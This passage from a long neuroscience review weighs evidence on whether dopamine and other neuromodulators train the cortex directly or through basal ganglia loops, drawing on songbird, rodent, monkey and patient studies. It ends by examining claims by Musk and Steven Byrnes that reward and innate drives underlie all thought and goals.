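Jordan and Keller then stimulated these axons while mice experienced the normal link between running and vision. Within minutes, V1 neurons came to respond less to visual motion during running, a change that normally takes days of early experience. Because the noradrenaline signal has no sign, it cannot determine whether a synapse should strengthen or weaken, and is better understood as permitting synapses to change. Jordan and Keller point out that V1 in mice gets very little dopamine, so noradrenaline is more likely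 to provide this kind of signal there.

### What reward adds in sensory cortex

Other experiments show that reward can change even V1. *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex* (Henschke, Dylda and colleagues, 2020) reports that the representation of a pattern in mouse V1 became stronger only when the pattern was associated with reward. This differs from Zhong and colleagues' finding in the medial areas, so the importance of reward may depend on the area, the task and how researchers measure the change.

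V1 can also learn when a reward is due. Marshall Shuler and Mark Bear reported in 2006 that after rats learned that a flash of light preceded water, the activity of some V1 neurons reflected the delay between the two. *Visual Cues Predictive of Behaviorally Neutral Outcomes* describes three patterns of activity: staying high until the expected time of the reward, staying low until then, and peaking around that time.

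The same study found that a flash followed by a neutral outcome did not produce this timing signal, although activity did persist after the flash. This counts against explaining the signal for water as self-supervised prediction alone, because a cortex that predicted all its inputs equally should have learned the timing of the neutral outcome too. Reward may therefore be necessary for this kind of prediction, or at least help to select what V1 learns to predict.

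Acetylcholine, not dopamine, is the leading candidate for the signal that teaches V1 these delays. It reaches the cortex from the basal forebrain, a group of nuclei near the bottom of the front of the brain. *Function of Selective Neuromodulatory Projections in the Mammalian Cerebral Cortex* reports that rats need this input to V1 to learn reward timing. *Contributions of cortical feedback to sensory processing in primary visual cortex* adds that the input affects the learning of new delays but not the expression of delays the rats already know. We would expect this pattern if acetylcholine helps synapses change instead of merely adjusting activity.

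The acetylcholine signal partly resembles a reward prediction error. *Cholinergic activity reflects reward expectations and predicts behavioral responses* (Hegedüs, Sviatkó and colleagues, 2022) found that acetylcholine neurons in mice responded more strongly to surprising rewards than to expected ones. However, punishments also increased their activity, whereas a reward prediction error should fall after a punishment. The signal also varies across the basal forebrain. *A functional topography within the cholinergic basal forebrain for encoding sensory cues* found that neurons near the front responded more when a reward failed to arrive, and neurons near the back responded more to punishment.

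Acetylcholine could therefore mark when something important happens. That may be enough to teach V1 a delay, since the timing of the signal determines which delay the neurons learn. The signal would be less useful for deciding whether the outcome was good or bad. Acetylcholine also doesn't seem to serve every kind of learning. Yogesh and Keller (2025) report in *Activity in serotonergic axons in visuomotor areas of cortex* that visual mismatches activate noradrenaline axons in visual cortex but not acetylcholine axons.

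Noradrenaline may also carry reward errors in the frontal cortex. In *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons*, Su, Kosillo and colleagues (2026) trained mice to choose between two water spouts whose chances of reward kept changing. Noradrenaline axons in the frontal cortex were more active when the outcome was better than the mouse's recent experience would predict. Su and colleagues propose that noradrenaline brings learning signals to the cortex while dopamine brings similar ones to the basal ganglia. If they are right, the cortex could learn from reward without much dopamine. But they did not test whether this noradrenaline activity changes cortical synapses during the task. Their result also complicates the case against dopamine, because any dopamine these axons release there might follow reward errors too.

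Reward can improve human perception even when people are not trying to learn. In 2009, Aaron Seitz, Dongho Kim and Takeo Watanabe gave drops of water to volunteers who had gone without food and drink. With each drop, they showed one eye stripes of a particular orientation, while flashing patterns in the other eye kept the volunteers from consciously seeing the stripes. The volunteers became better at seeing the rewarded orientation, but only with the trained eye. This result makes deliberate attention an unlikely explanation and suggests a change at an early stage of vision, where signals from the two eyes are still partly separate. The experiment did not identify the chemical responsible.

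### Dopamine and links between neutral events

The evidence so far suggests that sensory predictions need no reward signal and that dopamine deals with reward. In 2017, Melissa Sharpe and colleagues challenged this division by testing whether dopamine helps rats learn that one neutral event predicts another.

They combined blocking with sensory preconditioning. In ordinary preconditioning, a rat experiences cue C followed by cue X, with no reward. Later, X comes before food. If the rat then looks for food when it hears or sees C alone, it must have linked C to X, because C was never paired with food.

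To block this learning, Sharpe and colleagues first taught rats that another cue, A, predicted X. They then presented A together with C or D, again followed by X. Because A already predicted X, there was little left to learn about C or D. For comparison, two new cues, E and F, also came before X. In 18 rats, the experimenters used light to activate dopamine neurons in the VTA for two seconds at different times. After X had been paired with sugar pellets, the rats responded as follows:

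| Cue tested | What came before X | When dopamine neurons were activated | Looking for food |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | E and F | Not activated | Frequent |
| D | A and D | Two to three minutes after X | Infrequent |
| C | A and C | At the start of X | More frequent than for D |

In 19 control rats, whose dopamine neurons did not respond to the light, C was blocked just like D. When the experimenters later made the pellets unappealing by pairing them with nausea, the rats looked for food less often in response to C. This suggests that C had made them expect the pellets themselves, and that C had not just become attractive.

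In a second experiment, researchers silenced the dopamine neurons for 2.5 seconds as one neutral cue ended and the next began. The rats later responded less to that first cue than to one from a pair learned with normal dopamine. The main comparisons in both experiments had modest statistical support (p = 0.049 and p = 0.037).

The blocking result also helps separate prediction from simple association. D came before X eight times, so a rule that links events that occur together should have connected them. But the rats learned little, because X was already predicted. This is evidence that animals can learn about neutral events from prediction errors, although it doesn't show that the learning happened in the cortex.

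The follow-up *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* argues against the explanation that the standard account would suggest, that dopamine simply added value to C. Rats did not treat a cue learned with the help of dopamine as rewarding in itself. Too many pairings also weaken the later response, and rats given 48 pairings of two neutral cues looked for food less than rats given the usual 12. Extra dopamine hastened this decline, although added value should have made the rats look for food more. *Preconditioned cues have no value*, from the same laboratory, defends the assumption that such cues carry no stored value of their own.

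The stimulated rats did not learn any faster that X led to food, which they should have done if dopamine had made X more noticeable.

*Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships* (Roughley, Marcus and Killcross, 2021), from a separate group, supports a role for dopamine in this kind of learning. The researchers gave rats a D1 or D2 blocker before pairing two neutral cues, then paired one of the cues with a mild shock. The blockers weakened the rats' later fear of the other cue. But the drugs acted throughout the body, so this experiment is no better than VTA stimulation at showing where the learning happens.

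*The prediction-error hypothesis of schizophrenia* (Millard, Bearden and colleagues, 2021), a review that Sharpe co-wrote, concludes that dopamine errors teach the brain to link events whether or not they are rewarding. It suggests that different circuits use the signal for neutral and rewarding information. Under the stricter definition of a teaching signal used here, however, the experiments are also consistent with dopamine playing only a permissive role. The two-second pulse contained no information about which cues to link, which the neurons active at the time could have supplied. Silencing dopamine also weakened learning without reversing it.

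The view that dopamine trains only the striatum depends largely on where these links form. They might form in the striatum, where Costa, Shimbo and colleagues found dopamine errors for neutral cues. If they form in the cortex, even self-supervised prediction may need dopamine to work at full speed. The new images that Zhong and colleagues used in unrewarded corridors could have triggered dopamine release. Repeating that experiment with the dopamine neurons silenced would show whether the same learning happens without dopamine.

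### What "most" could mean

The claim that most cortical learning is self-supervised could refer to the number of synapses that change, the amount of information they store, the number of cortical areas involved or the contribution to behaviour. It could be true by some of these measures and false by others. For example, prediction might shape nearly every synapse in the visual cortex, while a few synapses changed by reward determine how an animal responds to what it sees.

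Zhong and colleagues come closest to measuring the proportion of cortical learning that occurs without reward. They report that most of the plasticity they saw in visual cortex also occurred without reward, but they do not give a percentage. Dividing the change in unrewarded mice by the change in trained mice would give one. For example, if the share of selective neurons rose by 10 percentage points with reward and 8 without, exposure would be enough to produce 80 per cent of the increase. This percentage would count neurons that changed their responses, not synapses, and would not measure how many had learned by prediction.

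A figure from visual cortex would also be weak evidence about the rest of the cortex. In the motor cortex, silencing the dopamine input stopped mice from learning to reach. An unrewarded comparison would be hard to run there, because a mouse has little reason to keep reaching without a reward, whereas it sees the walls of a corridor whether or not it gets water.

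## Whether the basal ganglia teach the cortex through the thalamus

In the rats that learned to reach with levodopa pumps, the missing information about success may have come to the cortex from the basal ganglia through the thalamus. If what the striatum learns from dopamine changed cortical synapses as well as cortical activity, reward could train the cortex without a dopamine error signal arriving there.

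Alternatively, the loop might only select among cortical activities. The striatum would then store what the animal had learned from reward and have to apply it each time the animal acted. An experimenter can distinguish between these possibilities by switching off the basal ganglia's contribution after long practice and testing whether the animal can still perform the skill.

### How a temporary bias could become permanent

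In 2007, Gregory Ashby, John Ennis and Brian Spiering proposed a model of how skills become automatic. In outline, it works as follows:

1. A cue activates neurons in sensory cortex. Their direct connections to the frontal neurons for each possible response are weak, so the cue alone favours no response.
2. The cue also activates the striatum, where dopamine strengthens the synapses behind the rewarded response over a number of trials.
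3. The next time the cue appears, the striatum's output releases part of the thalamus, which excites the cortical neurons for that response.
4. The cortical neurons for the cue and the response are now repeatedly active together. A Hebbian rule strengthens the direct connection between them, with no reward signal.
5. Eventually the direct connection is strong enough to produce the response by itself, and the bias from the basal ganglia is no longer necessary.

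The Hebbian rule in step 4 would strengthen a bad habit as readily as a good one. It works here only because the striatum has already made the rewarded response the most common one. If the loop selects the right response on 80 per cent of trials, the right connection strengthens four times as often as the wrong one.

Teşileanu, Ölveczky and Balasubramanian (2017), in *Rules and mechanisms for efficient two-stage learning in neural circuits*, worked out the mathematics for a similar arrangement. They call the area that supplies the bias the tutor and the area that stores the skill the student. A synapse onto a student neuron changes by

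weight change = learning rate × recent input activity × (tutor's firing − threshold)

Suppose the threshold is 80 spikes a second. If the tutor fires at 100, the student neuron's active inputs strengthen, and if it fires at 60, they weaken. The rule does not include reward. Each student neuron also has its own tutor signal, so one neuron's inputs can strengthen while its neighbour's weaken, which a uniform dopamine signal cannot produce.

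The tutor must still learn which way to push each neuron. In one version of the model, the tutor's firing varies at random from one attempt to the next. After each attempt, the firing shifts toward the variation in that attempt if the result was better than the recent average, and away from it if the result was worse. This requires only a single number for success, which dopamine could supply. The simulated bird needed around 10,000 repetitions, which is realistic for a zebra finch that sings about 1,000 times a day and takes a month to perfect its song.

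Teşileanu and colleagues also found that the tutor's signal has to match the way the student's synapses change. If the synapses respond to how far the tutor's firing is above or below the threshold, the firing should follow the current error, averaged over less than a tenth of a second. Other synapses respond mainly to whether the tutor's firing is rising or falling. With these, if the firing followed the current error, a constant error would produce constant firing and very little learning. The firing has to keep rising while the output is too low, so the tutor has to add up the error over a longer period, about a second in one simulation.

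When the tutor averaged over too short a period, learning often failed and performance sometimes got worse, while averaging over too long a period only slowed learning. So a cortical area that receives a loop from the basal ganglia can't necessarily learn from it.

### Dopamine and the learning of birdsong

A young male zebra finch memorizes an adult's song and then practises for about two months until his own song matches it. The brain areas involved have rough counterparts in mammals:

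| Area in the songbird | What it does | Closest mammalian counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| HVC | Times the song | Premotor cortex |
| RA | Drives the neurons that control the vocal muscles | Motor cortex |
| Area X | Receives dopamine from the VTA | Striatum |
| DLM | Connects Area X with LMAN | Thalamus |
| LMAN | Varies and biases the song through RA | Frontal cortex |

HVC and RA form the motor pathway, and Area X, DLM and LMAN form the learning pathway. The motor pathway can produce a well-learned song without the learning pathway.

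The dopamine that reaches Area X carries an error signal about singing. In *Dopamine for performance evaluation*, Gadagkar (2025) describes recording with colleagues from VTA neurons that project there. They played a snippet of another syllable over half of a bird's renditions of one syllable, so that the bird seemed to have sung it wrong. Although no food or juice was involved, the neurons' firing dropped after a distorted syllable and rose after an undistorted one. The rise was smaller for a syllable that they distorted only 20 per cent of the time, as a prediction error should be.

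Two other research groups then used light to activate the dopamine axons in Area X whenever a syllable's pitch fell in a chosen range, and the birds shifted their pitch towards that range. Reducing the axons' activity instead shifted the pitch away from it. This reversal is strong evidence that dopamine was teaching, in this case in the basal ganglia.

### From LMAN to the motor pathway

In *A basal ganglia-forebrain circuit in the songbird biases motor output*, Andalman and Fee (2009) played a burst of noise to zebra finches whenever they sang one syllable above a certain pitch, or below it on other days. The birds learned to avoid the noise by shifting the pitch, by about 15 hertz a day on average. When LMAN was silenced with a drug after about four hours of learning, the pitch immediately went back by about 16 hertz, close to where it had been that morning. The new pitch therefore depended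 on a bias from LMAN.

Over several days, however, the pitch that the birds sang without LMAN moved too. The change in the motor pathway closely matched the bias of the day before, both in direction and in size. With rounded numbers, and a syllable that starts at 600 hertz, the pattern looks like this:

| Time | Pitch with LMAN active | Pitch with LMAN silenced | Bias from LMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
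| First morning | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| First afternoon | 615 | 600 | 15 |
| Second morning | 615 | 615 | 0 |
| Second afternoon | 630 | 615 | 15 |

The handover is probably slower than the table suggests. Andalman and Fee moved the target every day, so they could not follow a single change over time. Warren and his colleagues shifted the pitch of Bengalese finches' songs and then held it at the new level (Warren, 2012, *Neural mechanisms of hierarchically distinct forms of vocal learning in adult songbirds*). During the first two days at that level, silencing LMAN reversed 45 per cent of the change. This fell to 27 per cent after three or four days and 15 per cent after five or six, when the effect was no longer statistically significant.

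When the noise stopped, the birds gradually returned to their original pitch, even after the motor pathway had taken over the new pitch and it no longer depended on LMAN. The early part of this return also required LMAN, although no noise was guiding it.

These results fit the tutoring account very well, but the correlation between the bias and the later change does not prove that the bias causes the change. Andalman and Fee acknowledge that the motor pathway might evaluate the song separately and change in the same way a day later.

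Charlesworth, Warren and Brainard (2012), in *Covert skill learning in a cortical-basal ganglia circuit*, make that less likely. They blocked the receptors in RA that carry nearly all of LMAN's input, and then trained finches with noise for 4 to 14 hours. The birds' pitch hardly changed during training, but as soon as the drug washed out, their pitch shifted by about 1 per cent, as much as in birds that had trained normally. The learning pathway had acquired the right change while it had no influence on the song, whereas the motor pathway had not improved despite the same practice and noise.

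The drug might also have blocked plasticity in RA, since synapses there may need the same receptors to change. But Charlesworth and colleagues saw no learning when they silenced LMAN without blocking RA's receptors. So the motor pathway does not seem to learn the new pitch by itself within hours, though it could still do so over days. To test this, an experimenter could let a bird learn a new pitch, silence LMAN's axons in RA for several days, and check whether the motor pathway still comes to produce the new pitch on its own.

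Some song learning does not follow this route. Warren found that finches without LMAN could no longer shift their pitch to avoid noise, but could still change the order of their syllables. Another loop through the basal ganglia might be responsible, or the motor pathway might learn the order directly. The learning pathway can even hinder recovery from brain damage. Finches usually recover their song in about a week after damage to part of HVC. Thompson, Wu and colleagues report in *Auditory-Dependent Vocal Recovery in Adult Male Zebra Finches is Facilitated by Lesion* that removing the learning pathway's output helps them do so.

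### How far the birds resemble mammals

In both songbirds and mammals, dopamine reaches a striatal area whose output returns through the thalamus, but the details differ. According to *Analogies of human speech and bird song*, Area X contains all the main cell types of the mammalian striatum, along with cells like those of the pallidum, which is a separate part of the basal ganglia in mammals. Birds also lack a layered cortex, and the song system serves a single behaviour, whereas the mammalian loop deals with many actions that compete for the same muscles.

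In the songbird, the thalamus excites LMAN, which then teaches RA. Both areas resemble cortex, so this is an example of one cortex-like area teaching another under the influence of the basal ganglia. In mammals, the loop might similarly bias a frontal area, which then trains the motor cortex. Ashby and colleagues' model is more direct, because the same frontal neurons receive the bias and have their inputs strengthened.

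### The order of change in monkeys

If the striatum trains the cortex, striatal neurons should change first. Pasupathy and Miller (2005), in *Different time courses of learning-related activity in the prefrontal cortex and striatum*, recorded from both areas at once in two monkeys, from 279 caudate and 432 lateral prefrontal neurons in total. The monkeys learned to look left after one picture and right after another. Once they did this reliably, the experimenters reversed the rule without warning.

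After a reversal, neurons in both areas gradually came to signal the direction of the coming eye movement soon after the picture appeared. In the caudate, this change was fastest at about the fourth correct trial and complete by the sixth. In the prefrontal cortex, it was fastest at the seventh and complete by the twelfth. The monkeys' choices improved even more slowly, taking about 20 correct trials with each picture, and matched the change in the prefrontal neurons more closely than the change in the caudate neurons.

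Pasupathy and Miller suggest that dopamine quickly trains the striatum, which then trains the prefrontal cortex through slower Hebbian learning. They also suggest an alternative, that the two areas learn separately and the monkey relies on the slower, more flexible one. The recordings fit both explanations, because an earlier change in one area need not cause a later change in the other.

The order may also depend on the task. Cromer, Machon and Miller (2010), in *Rapid Association Learning in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, found that prefrontal activity changed earlier and more suddenly when the monkeys never had to reverse what they had learned. Part of the delay in the earlier experiment may therefore have come from suppressing the old rule, in which case slow tutoring would explain less of it.

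### Cortical control that depends on the striatum

Aaron Koralek and colleagues tested the striatum's role more directly in 2012. They connected neurons in rodents' motor cortex to a computer that played a tone. One group of neurons raised the pitch and another lowered it, and the animal earned a reward by bringing the tone to a target pitch, without having to move. As rats improved, their striatal neurons changed their firing, and activity in the striatum and motor cortex became more closely coordinated. Mice that lacked NMDA receptors in their striatal neurons, and therefore much of the plasticity there, failed to learn.

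This is good evidence that learning to control cortical neurons depends on plasticity in the striatum, but it does not show that the cortex stores what is learned. The striatum might have stored the skill throughout and driven the cortical neurons toward the correct activity on every trial. Silencing the striatum in well-practised animals would help distinguish these explanations.

Michel Desmurget and Robert Turner did something close to this in 2010, with ordinary movements. They temporarily inactivated the main output nucleus of the basal ganglia in monkeys that had long practised a sequence of arm movements. The movements became slower and smaller, but the monkeys still produced the sequence fluently and in the right order. Evidently they no longer needed the basal ganglia's output to remember the sequence. It is less clear whether that output had trained the cortex, because the experimenters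 did not block it during learning.

### When the cortex teaches the striatum

Other skills seem to move the opposite way. In 2015, Risa Kawai, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues rewarded thirsty rats for pressing a lever twice with 0.7 seconds between the presses. Each rat was free to find its own way of doing this, as BrainFacts' *Brain Mechanisms of Skill Learning* explains, and settled on an elaborate personal routine that filled the time. After the experimenters removed the motor cortex, the rats still performed these routines nearly as well as before. Rats that lost their motor cortex before training could press the lever but never mastered the timing.

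Later work from the same laboratory traced the skill to the outer part of the striatum, where damage destroyed the routines. In 2022, the laboratory reported that rats needed the motor cortex neurons that project to the striatum to learn the routine, but not to perform it once learned. Silencing the thalamic neurons that project to the striatum, however, disrupted even a well-practised routine. The basal ganglia can drive movement through the brainstem, so they do not need the motor cortex to carry out the routines they have stored.

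*Remembrance of things practiced with fast and slow learning* (Murray and Escola, 2020) models this kind of transfer. In the model, a cortical pathway learns fast and produces the right behaviour early on, while a subcortical pathway learns slowly and gradually takes over producing it. This reverses the roles in Ashby and colleagues' model.

To learn this way, the striatum has to learn from actions it did not choose. Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues (2025) show how it could in *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning*. In their model, once an action has begun, signals from elsewhere in the brain activate both the Go and the No neurons for that action. Whether dopamine then rises or falls, it changes the synapses for the action the animal took, even if the motor cortex selected it. Similarly, the learning pathway in Charlesworth and colleagues' finches learned from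 song variations that other areas had produced.

The results in rats seriously challenge the idea that the basal ganglia always teach the cortex, but they do not show that the cortex never learns from the basal ganglia. The outcome seems to depend on the skill. Mice still need the motor cortex to make a practised reach for food, so the striatum cannot have taken over that skill completely. The brainstem may be able to produce a routine of body movements and lever presses, while precise control of the paw needs the cortex.

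Cortical tutoring also leaves open how the cortex acquired anything useful to teach. The cortex might have learned from dopamine directly or by predicting the results of movements. Or it might have supplied only useful variation, while the striatum did all the learning from reward.

### Dopamine and representations that change over weeks

In most of these experiments, the animal could already make the choices or movements in some form. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (Liebana, Laffere and colleagues, 2025) followed mice from their first day on an unfamiliar task. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned water by turning a wheel to move the pattern to the centre. Thirty of the 40 mice learned the task, taking a median of 19 days to reach 70 per cent correct.

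Some mice learned how to respond to a pattern on either side, while others learned the response to one side only and made the opposite choice whenever that side was blank. A mouse's early preference for turning the wheel one way predicted which strategy it would use weeks later.

Dopamine in the dorsal striatum reflected these differences. At first it rose mostly when the mice received water. Later it also rose when they saw the patterns, and in mice with a one-sided solution it rose mainly for the side they had learned about. Manipulating dopamine with light changed particular links between patterns and choices, and the effects differed from those of extra water.

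A standard model that attaches values to a fixed set of states could not reproduce this, but a network with more than one layer could if it had several teaching signals that each changed only some of the connections. In such a network, learning changes the representation of the pattern as well as the response to it. Liebana and colleagues conclude that the mice refined their representations during training.

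This is strong evidence that striatal dopamine guides learning from the beginning. It is much weaker evidence that the striatum trains the cortex, because the study measured dopamine in the striatum and inferred the changing representation from a model. The representation might be in the cortex, and the loop might have shaped it, but so might dopamine in the cortex or self-supervised prediction. Recording from visual and frontal cortex over the same weeks while blocking the loop's output would help show which of these shaped it.

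### How much of cortical reward learning this route could explain

Tutoring avoids several difficulties of the direct view. The sparse supply and slow removal of dopamine in the cortex hardly matter, because fast transmitters such as glutamate carry the bias. The loop can also give different cortical neurons different signals.

The loop could also explain how the rats with levodopa pumps learned. Their dorsal striatum still had most of its dopamine and could have learned which reaches succeeded. The loop would then have favoured those reaches. On this account, dopamine teaches the striatum but only permits learning in the motor cortex. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it fits the evidence better than either a dopamine error signal sent directly to the cortex or learning in the striatum alone.

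The basal ganglia, however, can send only limited information by this route. Teşileanu and colleagues note that LMAN likewise has too few neurons to guide every synapse in RA separately. The cortex would have to learn a detailed representation of a face or a melody another way, most likely by prediction.

The loop also returns mainly to the frontal lobe. It could plausibly account for much of the reward-based learning in the motor and prefrontal cortex, including the slow changes in Wang and colleagues' model. It might contribute in the inferotemporal cortex, which has its own loop. It explains reward timing in V1 poorly, and acetylcholine is the better candidate there.

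Even for the frontal cortex, the case depends heavily on evidence from birds. In mammals, striatal neurons sometimes change first, some cortical learning fails without striatal plasticity, and some practised skills survive without the basal ganglia's output. These findings come from different tasks and species, and no one has traced a bias from the basal ganglia into cortical synapses in a single experiment. The levodopa rats could be used to try this. If the loop supplies the missing information about success, silencing its output to the motor thalamus during training should stop the rats from learning, even with the pump running, but silencing it only after long practice should leave the skill largely intact.

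## What this means for the claim that reward ties thought to biological drives

Rewards such as food and warmth matter to animals because of their biological needs. If reward also trains or directs the cortex, thinking may depend on those needs much more than it seems to. Elon Musk, a founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, stated a popular version of this idea on Joe Rogan's podcast in September 2018. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said that "the cortex is mostly in service to the limbic system". The term "limbic system" loosely refers to several deep brain structures involved in emotion and motivation, usually including the amygdala and the hypothalamus. Musk said that most of the computing power behind people's reasoning goes into satisfying the limbic system, even though they may think their reasoning is in charge.

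Musk put it more bluntly in 2019, in the *Elon Musk* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said the limbic system doesn't understand what the cortex does. It is just hungry, tired or angry, and the cortex has to work out what to do about it. His main example was how much thought people put into sex when they aren't trying to have children. In a later interview, the podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Fridman objected that people also want to relieve suffering. Musk agreed that some do, and said he wants to understand the universe. He did not explain whether or how such goals arise from the limbic system.

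In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Steven Byrnes makes the more careful claim that all human desires, even for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from an innate reward function. He locates this function mainly in the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, thirst and body temperature.

Byrnes's *Two Subsystems* distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals, such as getting out of debt. No circuit in the hypothalamus represents debt, so a person has to learn what debt is before wanting to be rid of it. Byrnes therefore divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up over 90 per cent of the brain's volume, including the cortex, the striatum and most of the amygdala, and its output is useless until it has learned from experience. The steering subsystem,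 mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that evolution built in.

Byrnes mentions Musk as someone who tells a similar story, but objects to the "old brain, new brain" tradition behind it. That tradition holds that evolution added the limbic system to a reptilian brain and then added the cortex on top, but the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three.

### Three claims in one

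The idea that reward ties thought to drives combines three claims:

- **Knowledge:** reward forms what the cortex knows.
- **Selection:** reward decides which thoughts and actions win.
- **Origin:** reward is where all goals come from.

The views on dopamine support them to different degrees:

| If dopamine | Knowledge | Selection | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| trains the cortex directly | Supported, at least in areas with enough dopamine | Supported | Left open |
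| trains only the striatum | Rejected for most of the cortex | Supported, through the loop | Left open |
| only adjusts cortical activity | Not supported | Partly supported | Left open |

The last row is marked "partly" because dopamine can affect which thought is selected without any learning. In the experiment by Vander Weele and colleagues, stimulating dopamine axons in the prefrontal cortex made rats favour one of two responses they already knew. But this counts as selection by reward only when reward changed the dopamine level.

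The claim about where goals originate stays open in every row of the table because it concerns what makes dopamine neurons fire, while the three views concern what dopamine does once it is released. For example, dopamine could train every synapse in the cortex while responding partly to things the animal had learned to value. It is also possible that the cortex learns everything by prediction and that every goal still begins with an innate reward.

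Reward can also influence which knowledge an animal uses without having produced that knowledge. In Zhong and colleagues' study, the visual cortex of unrewarded mice had already learned to tell the corridors apart, and water later gave the mice a reason to use the difference.

A weaker form of the knowledge claim could still be true, because drives can steer attention. Byrnes cites evidence that a newborn's brainstem turns the baby's attention towards faces. The baby's cortex could then learn about faces purely by prediction, but it would learn far more about them than about things the baby rarely attends to.

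### People who stop starting

Some of the best human evidence for the selection claim comes from a rare condition called auto-activation deficit. In 1984, Dominique Laplane and colleagues described three patients who had survived poisoning that damaged the basal ganglia on both sides, mainly in the pallidum, which contains output neurons. The patients had normal intelligence and little or no trouble moving, but they did almost nothing when left alone. When prompted, they could act and think much as before.

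Patients with this condition often say their mind is empty when nobody is talking to them. This suggests the basal ganglia help start thoughts as well as movements, as we would expect if the loop supports whatever plan is active in the cortex. But some patients count silently for long periods or repeat other pointless routines, so the emptiness is not always complete.

In their 2006 review of the forms of apathy, Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois consider auto-activation deficit the most severe. They contrast it with apathy in which people no longer care about outcomes, and with apathy in which they can no longer work out a plan. People with auto-activation deficit mainly struggle to turn a thought or an intention into action without outside help.

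In a 2008 experiment by Liane Schmidt and colleagues, participants squeezed a handgrip to win money, and a harder squeeze won a larger share of the sum on offer. Healthy people squeezed harder when more money was at stake. Patients with auto-activation deficit hardly did, although they could squeeze harder or more gently when told to. Their skin still sweated more for larger sums, so some part of the brain registered what the money was worth. In these patients, the process breaks down between registering the reward and working harder for it.

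These patients show that knowledge can outlast the normal influence of reward. Knowledge may still need that influence to form, since the patients were adults when the damage occurred and dopamine could have helped to train their cortex for decades beforehand. Their lesions are also better evidence about the basal ganglia than about dopamine, because most of the damage was to neurons that carry the striatum's output.

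Dopamine drugs can help at least some people with such damage. In 2013, Robert Adam, Masud Husain and colleagues described a man who became deeply apathetic after strokes damaged his pallidum on both sides. Levodopa made him more responsive to rewards, and so did a drug that activates dopamine receptors directly. The second drug cannot signal an error after each choice, so it probably helped by making his remaining circuits more responsive. One patient is weak evidence, but the result suggests that dopamine can restore motivation without acting as a teaching signal.

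### Mice that starve beside their food

Palmiter's dopamine-deficient mice are an even more extreme case. He and Qun-Yong Zhou reported in 1995 that the mice seem healthy at birth but soon stop gaining weight, and die of starvation at about four weeks unless they receive levodopa. After an injection, they move about and eat for several hours, until the drug wears off.

The dopamine-deficient mice still have a taste for food. In 2003, Claire Cannon and Palmiter found that they preferred sweetened water to plain water when they drank. The problem does not seem to lie in the cortex either, because when Mark Szczypka and colleagues restored dopamine to the dorsal striatum alone in 2001, the mice ate enough ordinary food to survive.

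Hunger signals from the hypothalamus therefore make a mouse eat only if there is dopamine in the striatum, which fits the selection claim well. But the speed of the effect suggests that the mice need dopamine to use what they know, even if it also teaches them. If levodopa worked only by teaching them to eat, what they learned should have lasted until the next day.

These mice hardly do anything without dopamine, so their failure to eat could also be part of a general failure to act. Rats with severe dopamine damage are similarly inactive, but John Marshall and colleagues reported in 1976 that such rats swam when placed in water. Like the patients who respond to a prompt, the rats could still act when the situation was urgent enough. Dopamine seems to matter most when an animal has to start acting without an outside prompt.

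### How hunger reaches the cortex without dopamine

Drives do not have to act through dopamine. Yoav Livneh, Mark Andermann and colleagues traced another route in 2017, from the hypothalamus to the insular cortex, an area that receives signals about taste and the state of the body. They trained mice to recognize a picture that predicted food and recorded from neurons in the insular cortex:

1. When the mice were hungry, many of these neurons responded strongly to the food picture.
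2. After the mice had eaten their fill, the response disappeared.
3. The experimenters then activated hunger neurons in the hypothalamus of the full mice. The response to the food picture came back, and so did the mice's interest in food.

The signal travelled from the hypothalamus to part of the thalamus, then to the amygdala and on to the insular cortex. None of these steps requires a dopamine neuron. But the experimenters did not remove dopamine from the brain, and hunger also affects dopamine neurons, so dopamine may still have contributed.

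In 2020, the same group found that activity in the insular cortex between pictures tracked the real state of the body. When they switched on the hunger neurons in a full mouse, it looked for food again, but this background activity still matched that of a full mouse. Here, too, the artificial drive changed what the mouse did while the cortex still accurately represented the state of its body.

The small supply of dopamine in the cortex limits how much dopamine can teach it, but these experiments show that we can't conclude from this that drives have little influence there. Hunger could change which cues the cortex responds to even in an area with no dopamine. The experiments did not test whether signals from the amygdala train cortical synapses as well as changing their activity.

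### Whether every goal begins as a drive

Byrnes gives three main arguments for the origin claim. The first concerns MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games by pursuing a reward. Byrnes argues that if the reward were always zero, the program would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. His second argument is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control friendly behaviour such as parenting, as well as aggression. The third is that a cortex that only predicts its inputs learns what is the case, and David Hume argued that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be.

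The rodent evidence is the strongest of these, though it shows only that some social motives are innate. The argument from Hume seems weaker to me than Byrnes thinks, because Hume's point is about logical deduction. A brain might acquire a new goal through a causal process that involves no valid reasoning.

The MuZero argument depends on whether people learn as MuZero does. A system can also act without any reward, by predicting what a person would do next and then doing it. It will then appear to have the person's goals. Byrnes accepts that today's language models get most of their abilities this way, but he argues that nothing in biology works like that. He thinks people imitate each other because they want to, and he traces that desire to an innate drive.

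Byrnes applies the same reasoning to someone on hunger strike. He argues that the desires for food and for freedom both come from innate drives, although it is natural to attribute the first to the body and the second to reason. He thinks the desire for freedom probably draws on social drives such as pride. Otherwise, he asks, why would the striker care about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of banknotes?

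A weakness of the claim that goals originate in biological drives is that someone can suggest a drive that might lie behind almost any goal. Byrnes admits that nobody knows which innate circuits make a person want to do a silly dance in front of a mirror. Until researchers can identify such circuits independently of the goals they are supposed to explain, the claim will be hard to prove wrong.

Byrnes also points to high-functioning sociopaths, who understand other people and the rules of society but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. Their case suggests that knowing what others consider right does not make a person care about it. But we would need evidence about their brains to show that they lack an innate circuit.

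### Linking learned concepts to innate signals

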